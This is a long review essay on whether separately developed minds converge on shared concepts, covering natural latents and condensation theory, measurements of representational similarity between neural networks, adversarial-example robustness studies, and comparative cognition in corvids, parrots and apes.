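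Number, the concept that Minsky thought most certain to recur, is also not an obvious case of a natural latent. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, none of them contains the information that there are three objects. One could look for "three" in many different trios, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a trio.

A further gap is that Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, however clumsy. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must contain the same information, but that information may be mixed with much else and play no separate part in his thinking. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect real agents to use natural latents as such. An agent that can store or transmit only a limited amount will prefer the smallest latent that still explains how its observations are related. An agent that must avoid depending on any single observation will prefer quantities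 that it can recover from several. Both reasons are plausible, but they are presented as intuitions rather than theorems. In the terms used earlier for convergence, the theorem establishes that Bob is required to have certain information, but at most suggests that selection would favour having the concept.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to give a similar result for a whole system of concepts. According to *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026), both theories are attempts to show that agents who agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, must also share more abstract concepts.

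Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook with both tags saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Ordinary data compression minimises the total length of the notebooks and may turn them into an unreadable jumble, but condensation favours dividing the information into meaningful parts.

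*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. One coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and three more flips each select a word, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Looking up two words takes 4 bits if each word is stored separately, because each entry includes the topic. Storing the topic once, with tags for all three words, reduces this to 3 bits, exactly the amount of information in the two words.

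Eisenstat proved that any two systems that do well enough by this measure contain approximately the same information at corresponding levels. Natural latents deal with one shared quantity at a time, while condensation also covers concepts that apply to only some observations and details specific to a single one. The theorem does not show how to find a good system. Kirchner applied the measure to features extracted from small language models and found that it ranked extraction methods sensibly on simple data, but did not test whether two good systems agree.

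It is also unclear how often the theorem applies. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives an example in which each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice, and asks for examples that are "a bit less artificial". Even a picture of a tree is difficult, because information about a branch is hard to separate from information about the whole tree when the branch is nearly as large as the tree. In a random walk, different people could divide the path at different points. Each variable in one description would then depend on a few variables in the other, with no one-to-one match. If human and alien concepts were related in this way, translation would be possible, but few words would have an exact equivalent.

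### Objections to the mathematics

Two critical reviews of Wentworth's theory appeared in March 2023, two years before the translation theorem. A major complaint at the time was that the theorems held only in infinite limits, such as infinitely many variables or an infinite distance from the system. The world has finitely many windows, so a theorem about infinitely many would not explain the concept "window". Similarly, a gear's rotation matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance would not cover it. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected. The 2025 theorem largely removes this problem, since it needs only two sets of observations and gives an explicit bound on the error.

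A more persistent objection is that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of a wall or both to the right. Someone who describes them by their separate positions will find a natural latent, the side of the wall, because each position reveals it. But physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two numbers may be completely independent, in which case they share no information.

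Wentworth argues that the physical world has a preferred division because things interact mainly with their neighbours. An agent's senses also deliver information about one place at a time. The argument is strong for creatures with bodies, but it does not cover some descriptions that a physicist would find reasonable, such as the centre of mass. The 2025 theorem does not resolve the issue because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide their observations.

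Critics also pointed out that two agents can have the same information without both being able to use it. Cryptographers have functions that are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were an encrypted version of Alice's, each would determine the other and they would be equivalent under the theorem, but Alice couldn't feasibly read Bob's. This extreme case is unlikely, because evolved minds have no reason to encrypt their concepts, but it shows that the theorem guarantees translation only in principle. A proof that translation is also feasible would have to account for how agents encode their concepts and how much computation they can do. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that this part of the theory was missing.

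Finally, the theorem does not address abstractability, or whether the world usually allows short summaries. A natural latent can be as large and complicated as the observations themselves. If X₁ and X₂ were identical copies of an encyclopaedia, the natural latent would be the whole text. Abstractability has to be tested empirically, and Wentworth originally planned to do this by simulating realistic systems, calculating what information survives at a distance and checking whether the results look like human concepts. By March 2023 no major test of this kind had appeared, and critics doubted that the theory was the quickest way to produce one. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks were already comparing the concepts of different systems directly.

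### Whether the observer determines the concept

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, arguing that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar and not because of any fact about the world. A machine with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", but one with a black-and-white camera will not, even if both explore the same place.

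Harwood also describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it can store a separate instruction for every square and never form the concept "top half", but it will need the concept if its program has to be short. A second agent, which scores points for a white rim and a black centre, would need "rim" and "centre" instead. Memory limits and goals therefore affect abstractions even when the environment and the senses are the same. Restricting the hypothesis to minds with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals could rescue it, but Harwood thinks this would bring it close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

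Replying in the comments, Wentworth accepted only one of these restrictions in full, that the agents must have mostly the same environment. Similar senses help weaker agents converge, but more capable ones don't need them. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as science advanced. Wentworth conceded that the hypothesis would be refuted if agents with different constraints or goals did not converge, provided that their circumstances rewarded general capabilities and they acquired them. An agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating the world particle by particle, but it would need exponentially more computation, more data or both. Agents that must be accurate with limited computation and data will therefore end up with natural abstractions, whatever their goals.

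This reply deals with the grid game fairly well, since neither of Harwood's agents is general and 36 squares are few enough to handle one at a time. Another commenter observed that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. The reply also narrows the hypothesis to the agents that matter most here, since a civilization that builds radio telescopes must have general capabilities. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether an agent is generally capable without looking at its concepts. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss every alien that thought differently as not capable enough.

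Human cultures provide a partial test, since their members are all general reasoners with almost identical brains. A commenter on the 2021 post described the traditional navigators of Polynesia, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island, which may not exist, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, while the navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both groups crossed the same ocean successfully. People have since learned to explain each method in terms of the other, so the case supports the claim that capable minds can learn one another's concepts, but counts against the stronger claim that they will use the same ones by default.

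Concepts also differ in how much they depend on the things they describe. As another commenter argued, "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" probably also depends on human social instincts, which reflect many accidents of evolution. Something like justice could still matter to any alien that wanted to predict human behaviour. Whether "good" is a natural abstraction is a separate and harder question.

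### Convergence without naturalness

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which Kulveit proposed in May 2026, is a compromise between these positions. Kulveit accepts that different minds often arrive at the same abstractions, but explains this as biologists explain the resemblance between sharks and dolphins. Similar learners under similar pressures in similar environments find similar solutions. Their agreement may therefore be fragile, and it does not prove that the abstraction is a feature of the world. According to Kulveit, Wentworth's theorems identify one important source of convergence, which is when the world supplies a stable summary, but they do not establish which abstractions a particular learner will use.

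The main example is image recognition, where standard networks sort photographs much as people do. But changing the pixels in a picture of an apple, so slightly that a person sees only faint noise, can make the network label it a toaster with high confidence. The network and the person therefore use different concepts, even though they agree about ordinary photographs. Kulveit describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these networks required changes that also made sense to people. For instance, an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Kulveit concludes that systems trained on internet photographs converge on human-like visual concepts, but that this depends on an architecture that treats objects alike at different scales.

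In the comments, a defender of natural abstractions questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. The commenter regards the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, as close to universal. If these pressures were enough for convergence, it would extend to almost any mind, but a hypothesis that required more would be too weak to be interesting. Kulveit's own account supports part of this reply. Computation uses resources in any physical system, so every mind has a reason to compress what it knows. An apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, the separate quantities that a complete physical description must specify, but a mind that treats it as a single object can often manage with little more than its position and momentum. Kulveit therefore expects basic ideas about bodies in space to be highly convergent.

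Researchers still dispute whether those two pressures are enough to make minds share more specific concepts. The toaster example suggests that they are not, but it is weak evidence because a network that labels photographs does not have to predict how apples behave. A better test would compare agents that must predict and act in the same world but differ in senses, architecture and goals. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, their concepts should become more alike as the agents become more capable. If Kulveit is right, some differences should persist and become obvious when someone puts the concepts under strain.

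Kulveit expects aliens to share more of our concepts the more they have in common with us. Aliens living under the same physics would probably discover arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. Those that were also roughly our size and lived in similar surroundings would probably distinguish solids from liquids and have concepts such as containers, paths, tools and obstacles. Kulveit expects only aliens that had studied the Earth or learned from human records to have concepts like apples, chairs and money.

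## What separately trained neural networks have in common

If different minds tend to settle on the same concepts, separately trained neural networks should represent the same things in similar ways. Researchers can check this because a network turns each input into a list of numbers that they can compare with another network's. After a decade of comparisons, few researchers doubt that networks have something in common. They disagree about how much, and about whether the similarity comes from the world or from the networks' shared origins.

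### From matching features to one model of reality

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared image-recognition networks that had started from different random values and found that individual features partly matched one to one (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). Later studies varied more than the starting point. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists similarities between networks trained on photographs of objects and networks trained on photographs of places, and between networks trained with and without human labels. By 2023, researchers had found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to similar visual concepts in models with different architectures, tasks and training data.

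In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went much further with the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from images, text or sound. A photograph and its caption come from the same scene, so a network that learned enough from either kind of data should recover the same underlying structure. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

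This claim is stronger than the theorem about natural latents, which guarantees that two minds share certain information but allows them to arrange it differently. For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

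### Two measures of agreement

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same items and checking whether both treat the same ones as similar. They can't compare the networks number by number, because the 17th value in one has no connection with the 17th value in the other.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the simpler measure. For each item i, one lists the k items closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average fraction that the two lists share:

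(1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items. If k is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a lighthouse share four items, that photograph scores 0.4.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares everything at once. For each model, one fills in a table K with the similarity of every item to every other, then shifts the values so that each row and column averages zero. The score is

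CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the overall size of each table, so the score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. CKA therefore depends on how far apart all the items are, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest.

### Width, depth and the shuffling test

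Two models with nothing in common should score about zero on either measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that they often don't, and that the error grows with the size of the models. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, which is about what happens as models grow.

Part of the error comes from a model's width, the number of values in its representation of one item. A common width is 768, which is 0.75 times the 1,024 items in Huh and colleagues' test. Suppose that all 768 values are random noise in both models. Each item's similarity to itself is then about 768, while its similarity to any other item is positive or negative with a typical size of √768, or 28. Each row of the table has one large entry and 1,023 small ones. If all the entries are squared, the large one accounts for this share of the row:

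768² / (768² + 1,023 × 768) = 0.43

The large entries lie on the diagonal of both tables, so they always match, while the small ones mostly cancel out. As a result, CKA is about 0.43 for two models made of pure noise. At a width of 8,192, the largest in Gröger and colleagues' comparison, it would be about 0.89. Many of the values in a real network vary together, which lowers the chance score, but wider networks still score higher than they should.

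This hardly affects neighbour overlap. If model B's list were 10 items drawn at random from the other 1,023, its expected overlap with model A's list would be 10/1,023, or just under 1%, however wide the models are.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 chances for a high score by luck, and deeper networks give more.

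Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure how well the models score when there is nothing to find:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each goes with the wrong image.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the best one, exactly as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Set any real score below the threshold to zero, and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement still counts as 1.

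A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, but the models agreed only on which items were neighbours, not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than a common global arrangement.

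The correction considerably weakens the global trend, though a correlation of 0.45 remains. It weakens the original case less, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on comparing neighbours. They had reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

Bangachev and colleagues also explain how two networks could agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Suppose each network represents a thing as a sum of a few attributes, so that a wolf is roughly "animal" plus "furry" plus "dangerous". If the networks use the same attributes but weight them differently, wolves would be close to dogs in both, because they share so many attributes, but the exact distance would differ. In support of this, the team extracted individual attributes from many models and found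 that these often matched better than the full representations. They suspect that some of the advantage of wide models is real, because a wider network has more room to keep its attributes from interfering with one another.

### Whether the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods

Two replies appeared in the autumn of 2026. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once by comparing CKA, which is global and depends on exact distances, with neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores them. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share.

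This overlap was above chance in all 204 pairs after the shuffling test, and it generally rose with model size. Agreement fell sharply when the shared links also had to be of similar length. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the score dropped to 35% of its original value for the tree and 39% for neighbours. You et al. concluded that networks converge on which things go together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

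*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the October reply, casts doubt on the tree. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour result. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs of models, which is some evidence of wider structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they became more common as models grew.

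They mainly criticized the shuffling test. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the layer with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score. As models grow, that threshold can rise faster than the score itself, so the correction can remove or reverse a trend. It changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the comparison at the middle or last layer, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

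Their results also weaken the case for the Platonic hypothesis. Allowing for any stretching of distances that preserves their order explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement between vision and language models than simple rescaling did. This undercuts the defence that two models rank all the distances in the same order and merely stretch them differently. The size trends also depended on a minor step in preparing the data, in which Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values before comparing models. Without the trimming, the trend in one family reversed at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

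The claim that separately trained networks agree more than expected by chance is much safer than the claim that their agreement increases with capability. Nobody has shown that the remaining disagreement would disappear with scale, and researchers have not settled on a measure that could show it.

### How fine the agreement is

A score can be far above chance and still be low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test with one vision model and one language model and found a neighbour overlap of 0.135, which means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

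With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may not be very similar to it. A picture of a car may be closest to another car only because the collection contains few cars. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. The vision model's nearest neighbours now tended to be cars in the same pose, while the language model's tended to be captions about the same make of car. Both kinds of match are sensible. The models agreed well on broad categories but much less on how to arrange items within them. Better language models and more detailed captions did not eliminate this disagreement, and the improvement with language ability levelled off for recent models.

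Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection makes the test harder, since the ten nearest items out of millions are much more alike than the ten nearest out of a thousand. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays steady. This explains the collapse but doesn't refute Koepke and colleagues' interpretation, because two models with the same representation would agree at every scale.

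Agreement fades faster between models that have less in common. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 images to 16,384, the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model fell by about 90%. It fell by a little more than half between vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model that had started from different random values. Broad categories therefore survive large differences in design and data, but fine detail matches only between closely related models, as one would expect if much of the detail is contingent.

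### Similar representations and different reasoning

Even a perfect match between two networks' representations would not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, something must make it represent a dog rather than "a dog or a dimly lit horse". Correlation can't settle this, and similarity scores measure only correlations. One influential answer is that a state's content depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. To find that out, researchers have to intervene in a network and see what changes.

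*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the earlier layers, before a model's activity began to predict whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. Models were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The exception was mathematics, where they were more alike on the easier problems, perhaps because arithmetic allows fewer ways of reaching a correct answer.

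Usama and Chang then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from one model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and applied the probe to a different model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. To see whether the models used this information, they erased the part of the representation that the probe relied on. This changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all the main models had solved, and 5.5% on a set of 224 problems that most had solved.

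Usama and Chang conclude from this that language models share a way of reading a problem but not a way of reasoning about it. Their evidence is stronger for the shared reading than for the difference in reasoning. A probe that beats simple guessing by three percentage points has found very little information about correctness, so erasing that information would probably change few answers however the models reasoned. The later layers also have to prepare an output in each model's own vocabulary, which could make them diverge even if the reasoning were the same. Usama and Chang also used CKA without a shuffling correction, on groups of only about 200 problems, where the effect of width should be large.

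They also found that untrained models, with random values throughout, had an average CKA of 0.864, while the trained ones had 0.612. This is their most awkward result for any theory of convergence, because it suggests that training made the models less alike. Width alone might explain the higher CKA, but neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). The untrained models presumably resemble each other because they are all transformers and pass text through the same sequence of operations. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on a measure that compares the shifts between items, with untrained models scoring close to zero. Some of the resemblance between networks clearly comes from their architecture, but how much depends on the measure.

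### Images that fool networks but not people

These comparisons all use ordinary photographs and text. Adversarial examples, such as the apple that a network labels a toaster, test whether the agreement holds when someone deliberately looks for disagreement. To make one, an attacker calculates which tiny change to each pixel will push the network towards a wrong answer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observe in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that an image designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures. Such images have no comparable effect on humans, so separately trained networks share some tendencies in classification that people lack. Someone who looked only at the agreement between networks might mistake these tendencies for features of the world.

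Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that part of the difference lies in how people see. People learn what a cat is from many changing views rather than a single fixed image. Their eyes jitter constantly, the cat comes closer or moves away, and most of the visual field is blurred. To imitate this, they turned each small photograph into four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise and slight shifts in position, contrast and colour. The network had to classify all four at once. They also combined the predictions of its intermediate layers, because they had found that when an attack makes the last layers classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still respond as they would to a dog.

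On a standard set of attacks, the best version correctly classified 72% of altered images in a test with ten categories and 48% in a test with a hundred. It had not been trained on such attacks. Kulveit's example of the elephant that became a dinosaur comes from these networks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes another example, in which a cloud became a mountain by gaining a dark outline, with its white areas serving as snow.

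Later tests weaken Kulveit's conclusion that the change of architecture produced human-like concepts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the original attacks had failed partly because the added randomness and the voting made the slope of the network's error too jagged for the attacks to follow. They averaged out the randomness and designed new attacks on a version with simpler voting. These attacks reduced the released version's accuracy from 62% to 11% with ten categories and from 48% to 14% with a hundred. Some of the successful changes to the images looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not.

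The multi-resolution networks therefore still used concepts that differ from ours, and a determined attacker could find the difference. But the change of architecture did make some of their errors more human-like, and even this modest result is relevant to convergence. Engineers can choose whether a network views things at several scales, but any animal that moves around and has eyes will see the same object at many sizes. Human-like visual categories could therefore be fairly common among evolved creatures, even if machines develop them only when engineers make that design choice.

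### How independent the networks are

Starting a network from different random values is the weakest test of independence, because everything else stays the same, but even this change can matter. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes experiments from 2020 in which researchers copied a network at various points in training, then finished training the copies with the images in different orders. Copies of a tiny network that reads handwritten digits reached closely connected solutions even when they separated at the start. Copies of ResNet-50, a larger image-recognition network, did so only if they separated after about 20% of training. Small early differences led the larger network to separate solutions, much as Gould expected of evolution, although networks with separate solutions can still have similar representations.

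Neural networks can perform about equally well and still have very different representations, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows for image classifiers. Trucks were next to cars in every run, but some other categories changed places. These networks were limited to two-dimensional representations, which is an extreme case. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

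Training methods also affect how much separately trained networks agree. Shi and colleagues studied a very simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input. With ordinary training, separate runs never agreed on neighbours or distances to the required standard, however much data they received. Adding weight decay, a common technique that penalises large connection strengths, made agreement reliable once there was enough data. In another simplified model, two training objectives produced different distances but the same ranking of all the distances. If real networks behave similarly, some of their agreement exists because engineers everywhere use the same training methods. Experiments with larger image networks confirmed some of these predictions and contradicted others.

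Architecture may matter more than data in how closely language models match. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same architectural family matched better than models from the same developer or with the same source of data. In three of the four models tested, concepts on related topics formed clear groups, but synonyms with no obvious resemblance did so in only one. Words on the same topic often occur near each other, so the topic groups seem to reflect how people write more than a deeper agreement about meaning. The sample is small, and architecture, data and developer tend to vary together, so the paper doesn't settle whether architecture matters more than data.

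Today's largest models can't have fully independent training data because they all draw on the same web, as *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) that identified overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations. Comparing vision models with language models avoids the most obvious overlap, because one learns from pixels and the other from words. But three of the five families of vision models in the 204 pairs had learned from human labels or captions, so their training already included human categories.

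Koepke and colleagues' overlap of 0.135 is cleaner evidence, because their vision model, DINOv2, learned without labels or captions. It still learned from photographs that people chose to take, and the language model learned from descriptions by people who can see. Some of what the two models share must come from the visible world, or the descriptions would not fit the photographs. But both the photographs and the descriptions favour things of roughly our size that we find worth naming. The agreement on broad categories is therefore reasonable evidence about other creatures that see and handle such things, but much weaker evidence about a civilization whose senses and interests select a different part of the world.

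## What separately evolved brains have in common

Unlike neural networks, the brains of wild animals were not designed by engineers, but they share ancestry to very different degrees. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, while the lineages of octopuses and vertebrates separated more than 550 million years ago. A raven and a chimpanzee therefore share much more ancestry with each other than either does with an octopus.

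Brains can be alike in function (what they enable an animal to do) but differ in layout (how their parts are arranged and wired). The case for convergence began with function, when birds did unexpectedly well on tests designed for apes and children.

### Ravens, parrots and apes on the same tests

Researchers designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery to compare chimpanzees and orangutans with young children. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted it for animals with beaks and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at the ages of 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. Nine of the tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the experimenter shook an empty cup, which made no sound, and then lifted a second cup without shaking it. A raven that inferred from the silence that the first cup was empty would choose the second. The other six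 were social, such as working out which cup a person was trying to open.

The ravens did about as well as the apes with quantities and with the tasks labelled "theory of mind", and slightly worse with causes and communication. They did clearly worse at tracking food while the experimenter swapped or rotated the cups. This is surprising because ravens live partly by hiding food and finding it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor. The ravens already scored about as well at four months as they did at sixteen.

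The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theory-of-mind tasks included following a person's gaze, which is at most a first step towards understanding what someone else thinks. In an earlier study, macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on most of the battery, so the battery may be too coarse to distinguish a raven from a chimpanzee. When another team gave it to four species of parrot, the birds performed at chance level on every group of tasks, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The people who tested the ravens had also raised them, unlike those who tested the parrots, and this may have affected the scores.

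Tests of planning look more impressive. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) describes ravens that passed up a small immediate reward and took a tool or token instead, which they used the next day to get a larger reward. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment with eight California scrub-jays, members of the crow family (corvids). The jays got to know two rooms but were given breakfast in only one. During this time, their only food was powdered, so they could not store it. One evening, without warning, the experimenters gave them whole pieces of food. The jays hid an average of 16.3 pieces in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were full and had never been rewarded for choosing correctly. They may have been planning for the next morning, or they may simply have preferred to hide food where they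 had been hungry.

Scrub-jays also remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. In another experiment, they stored worms, which they prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer. After four hours, most looked for the worms. After five days, about six of the eight birds that had learned that worms rot went to the peanuts first, while most birds that had only ever found fresh worms still looked for them. The experimenters had removed all the food beforehand, so the jays could not have been following its smell.

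Similar mistakes might be better evidence of a similar mechanism than similar successes. Psychologists divide the development of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, into six stages. At stage 4, a child can retrieve an object after watching someone hide it, but may keep searching the old hiding place after seeing the object move to a new one. At stage 6, the child can work out where an object must be after someone has moved it out of sight. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of young corvids, most with 5 to 19 birds per species. Corvids go through the stages in the same order as children and make the same error along the way. The 18 ravens reached stage 4 at 54 days, stage 5 at 89 and stage 6 at about 110. Great apes and parrots also reach stage 6.

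An experiment with 14 adult New Caledonian crows suggests that the error may have different causes in different species. All 14 kept searching the old hiding place. The usual explanation was poor self-control, since the crows had to resist a choice that had been rewarded before. The experimenters trained one group to follow food in a moving human hand, and another to control their impulses in a task without hands. Only the first group improved. The crows had apparently failed because they were bad at watching hands, which is unlikely to be why infants fail.

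Comparisons of self-control itself have similar problems. In the exchange task, an animal receives some food and can trade it for something better if it holds off eating for long enough. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, report that one carrion crow waited 10 minutes and one African grey parrot waited 15. But the parrot had learned to obey the word "wait", and other grey parrots lasted only a few seconds, so such records are weak evidence about a whole species. When entire groups were tested with a two-second delay, chimpanzees were better than corvids and parrots at waiting for a larger amount of food. The birds were more willing to wait for tastier food than for more of the same. Crows and ravens that did well in the exchange task did not reliably do well in a second waiting task, so the two may not measure the same ability.

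Each of these experiments on its own leaves plenty of room for doubt, but two broader reviews, one covering eight kinds of ability and the other 28, concluded that corvids and parrots perform much like non-human primates. It is reasonable to accept that the groups have a similar range of abilities, but much less certain that they use those abilities in the same way or that the best birds equal apes in every respect.

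### Neuron counts and four shared features

Corvids and parrots have brains that weigh between 1 and 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee. But bird brains contain about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as primate brains, according to Güntürkün and colleagues. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex. The cortex holds 19% of the neurons in primates, while the pallium holds 62% in parrots and 78% in songbirds, the group that includes corvids.

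Ravens have about 1.2 billion pallial neurons, keas (large parrots from New Zealand) have 1.28 billion and chimpanzees have 7.4 billion. The birds have about a sixth as many as a chimpanzee, in a brain that weighs no more than a sixteenth as much. Birds can probably sustain so many because their neurons use little energy. A pigeon's neurons use about a third as much as a mammal's.

Güntürkün and colleagues identify four features that intelligent birds and mammals appear to have evolved separately. They call these "hard to replace", meaning that complex cognition may depend on them:

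- Many associative neurons. These lie between the areas that receive signals from the senses and the areas that control movement, so they can combine information of different kinds. Crows have twice as many as ostriches, whose bodies are more than 200 times larger.
- A prefrontal-like area. In mammals, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, handles rules, categories and plans. Birds have an area with the same role at the back of the forebrain, called the nidopallium caudolaterale or NCL.
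- A dense supply of dopamine to the association areas. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that, among other things, provides feedback about which actions succeeded.
- Flexible working memory. Monkeys and crows both keep information in mind through short bursts of coordinated activity. Researchers had previously thought that the neurons fired steadily for as long as the animal had to remember something.

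The resemblance between the NCL and the prefrontal cortex is the most striking of the four. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes experiments in which crows reported whether they had seen a faint signal. When the signal was so faint that the crows noticed it only about half the time, the activity of neurons in the NCL matched the crows' reports rather than the signal itself. Other NCL neurons respond to abstract rules and to categories such as "long" and "short", and some of the number neurons in crows are also there.

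It is less clear how the four features relate to intelligence. Pigeons also have an NCL with a rich dopamine supply, but they learn abstract rules more slowly than corvids and have more trouble applying them to new material. Having an NCL is therefore not enough to match corvids. Crows may do better because they have more associative neurons, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Crows have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have prefrontal neurons, but chimpanzees also have associative neurons elsewhere, so the comparison favours the birds. Güntürkün and colleagues describe the list of features as speculative and want researchers to test it in many more species.

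Crows and parrots also don't provide two independent origins of the NCL. Crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, have a tiny version of it with its own dense dopamine supply. The area therefore probably evolved before birds did, once in the shared ancestors of birds and crocodiles, and separately from its counterpart in mammals.

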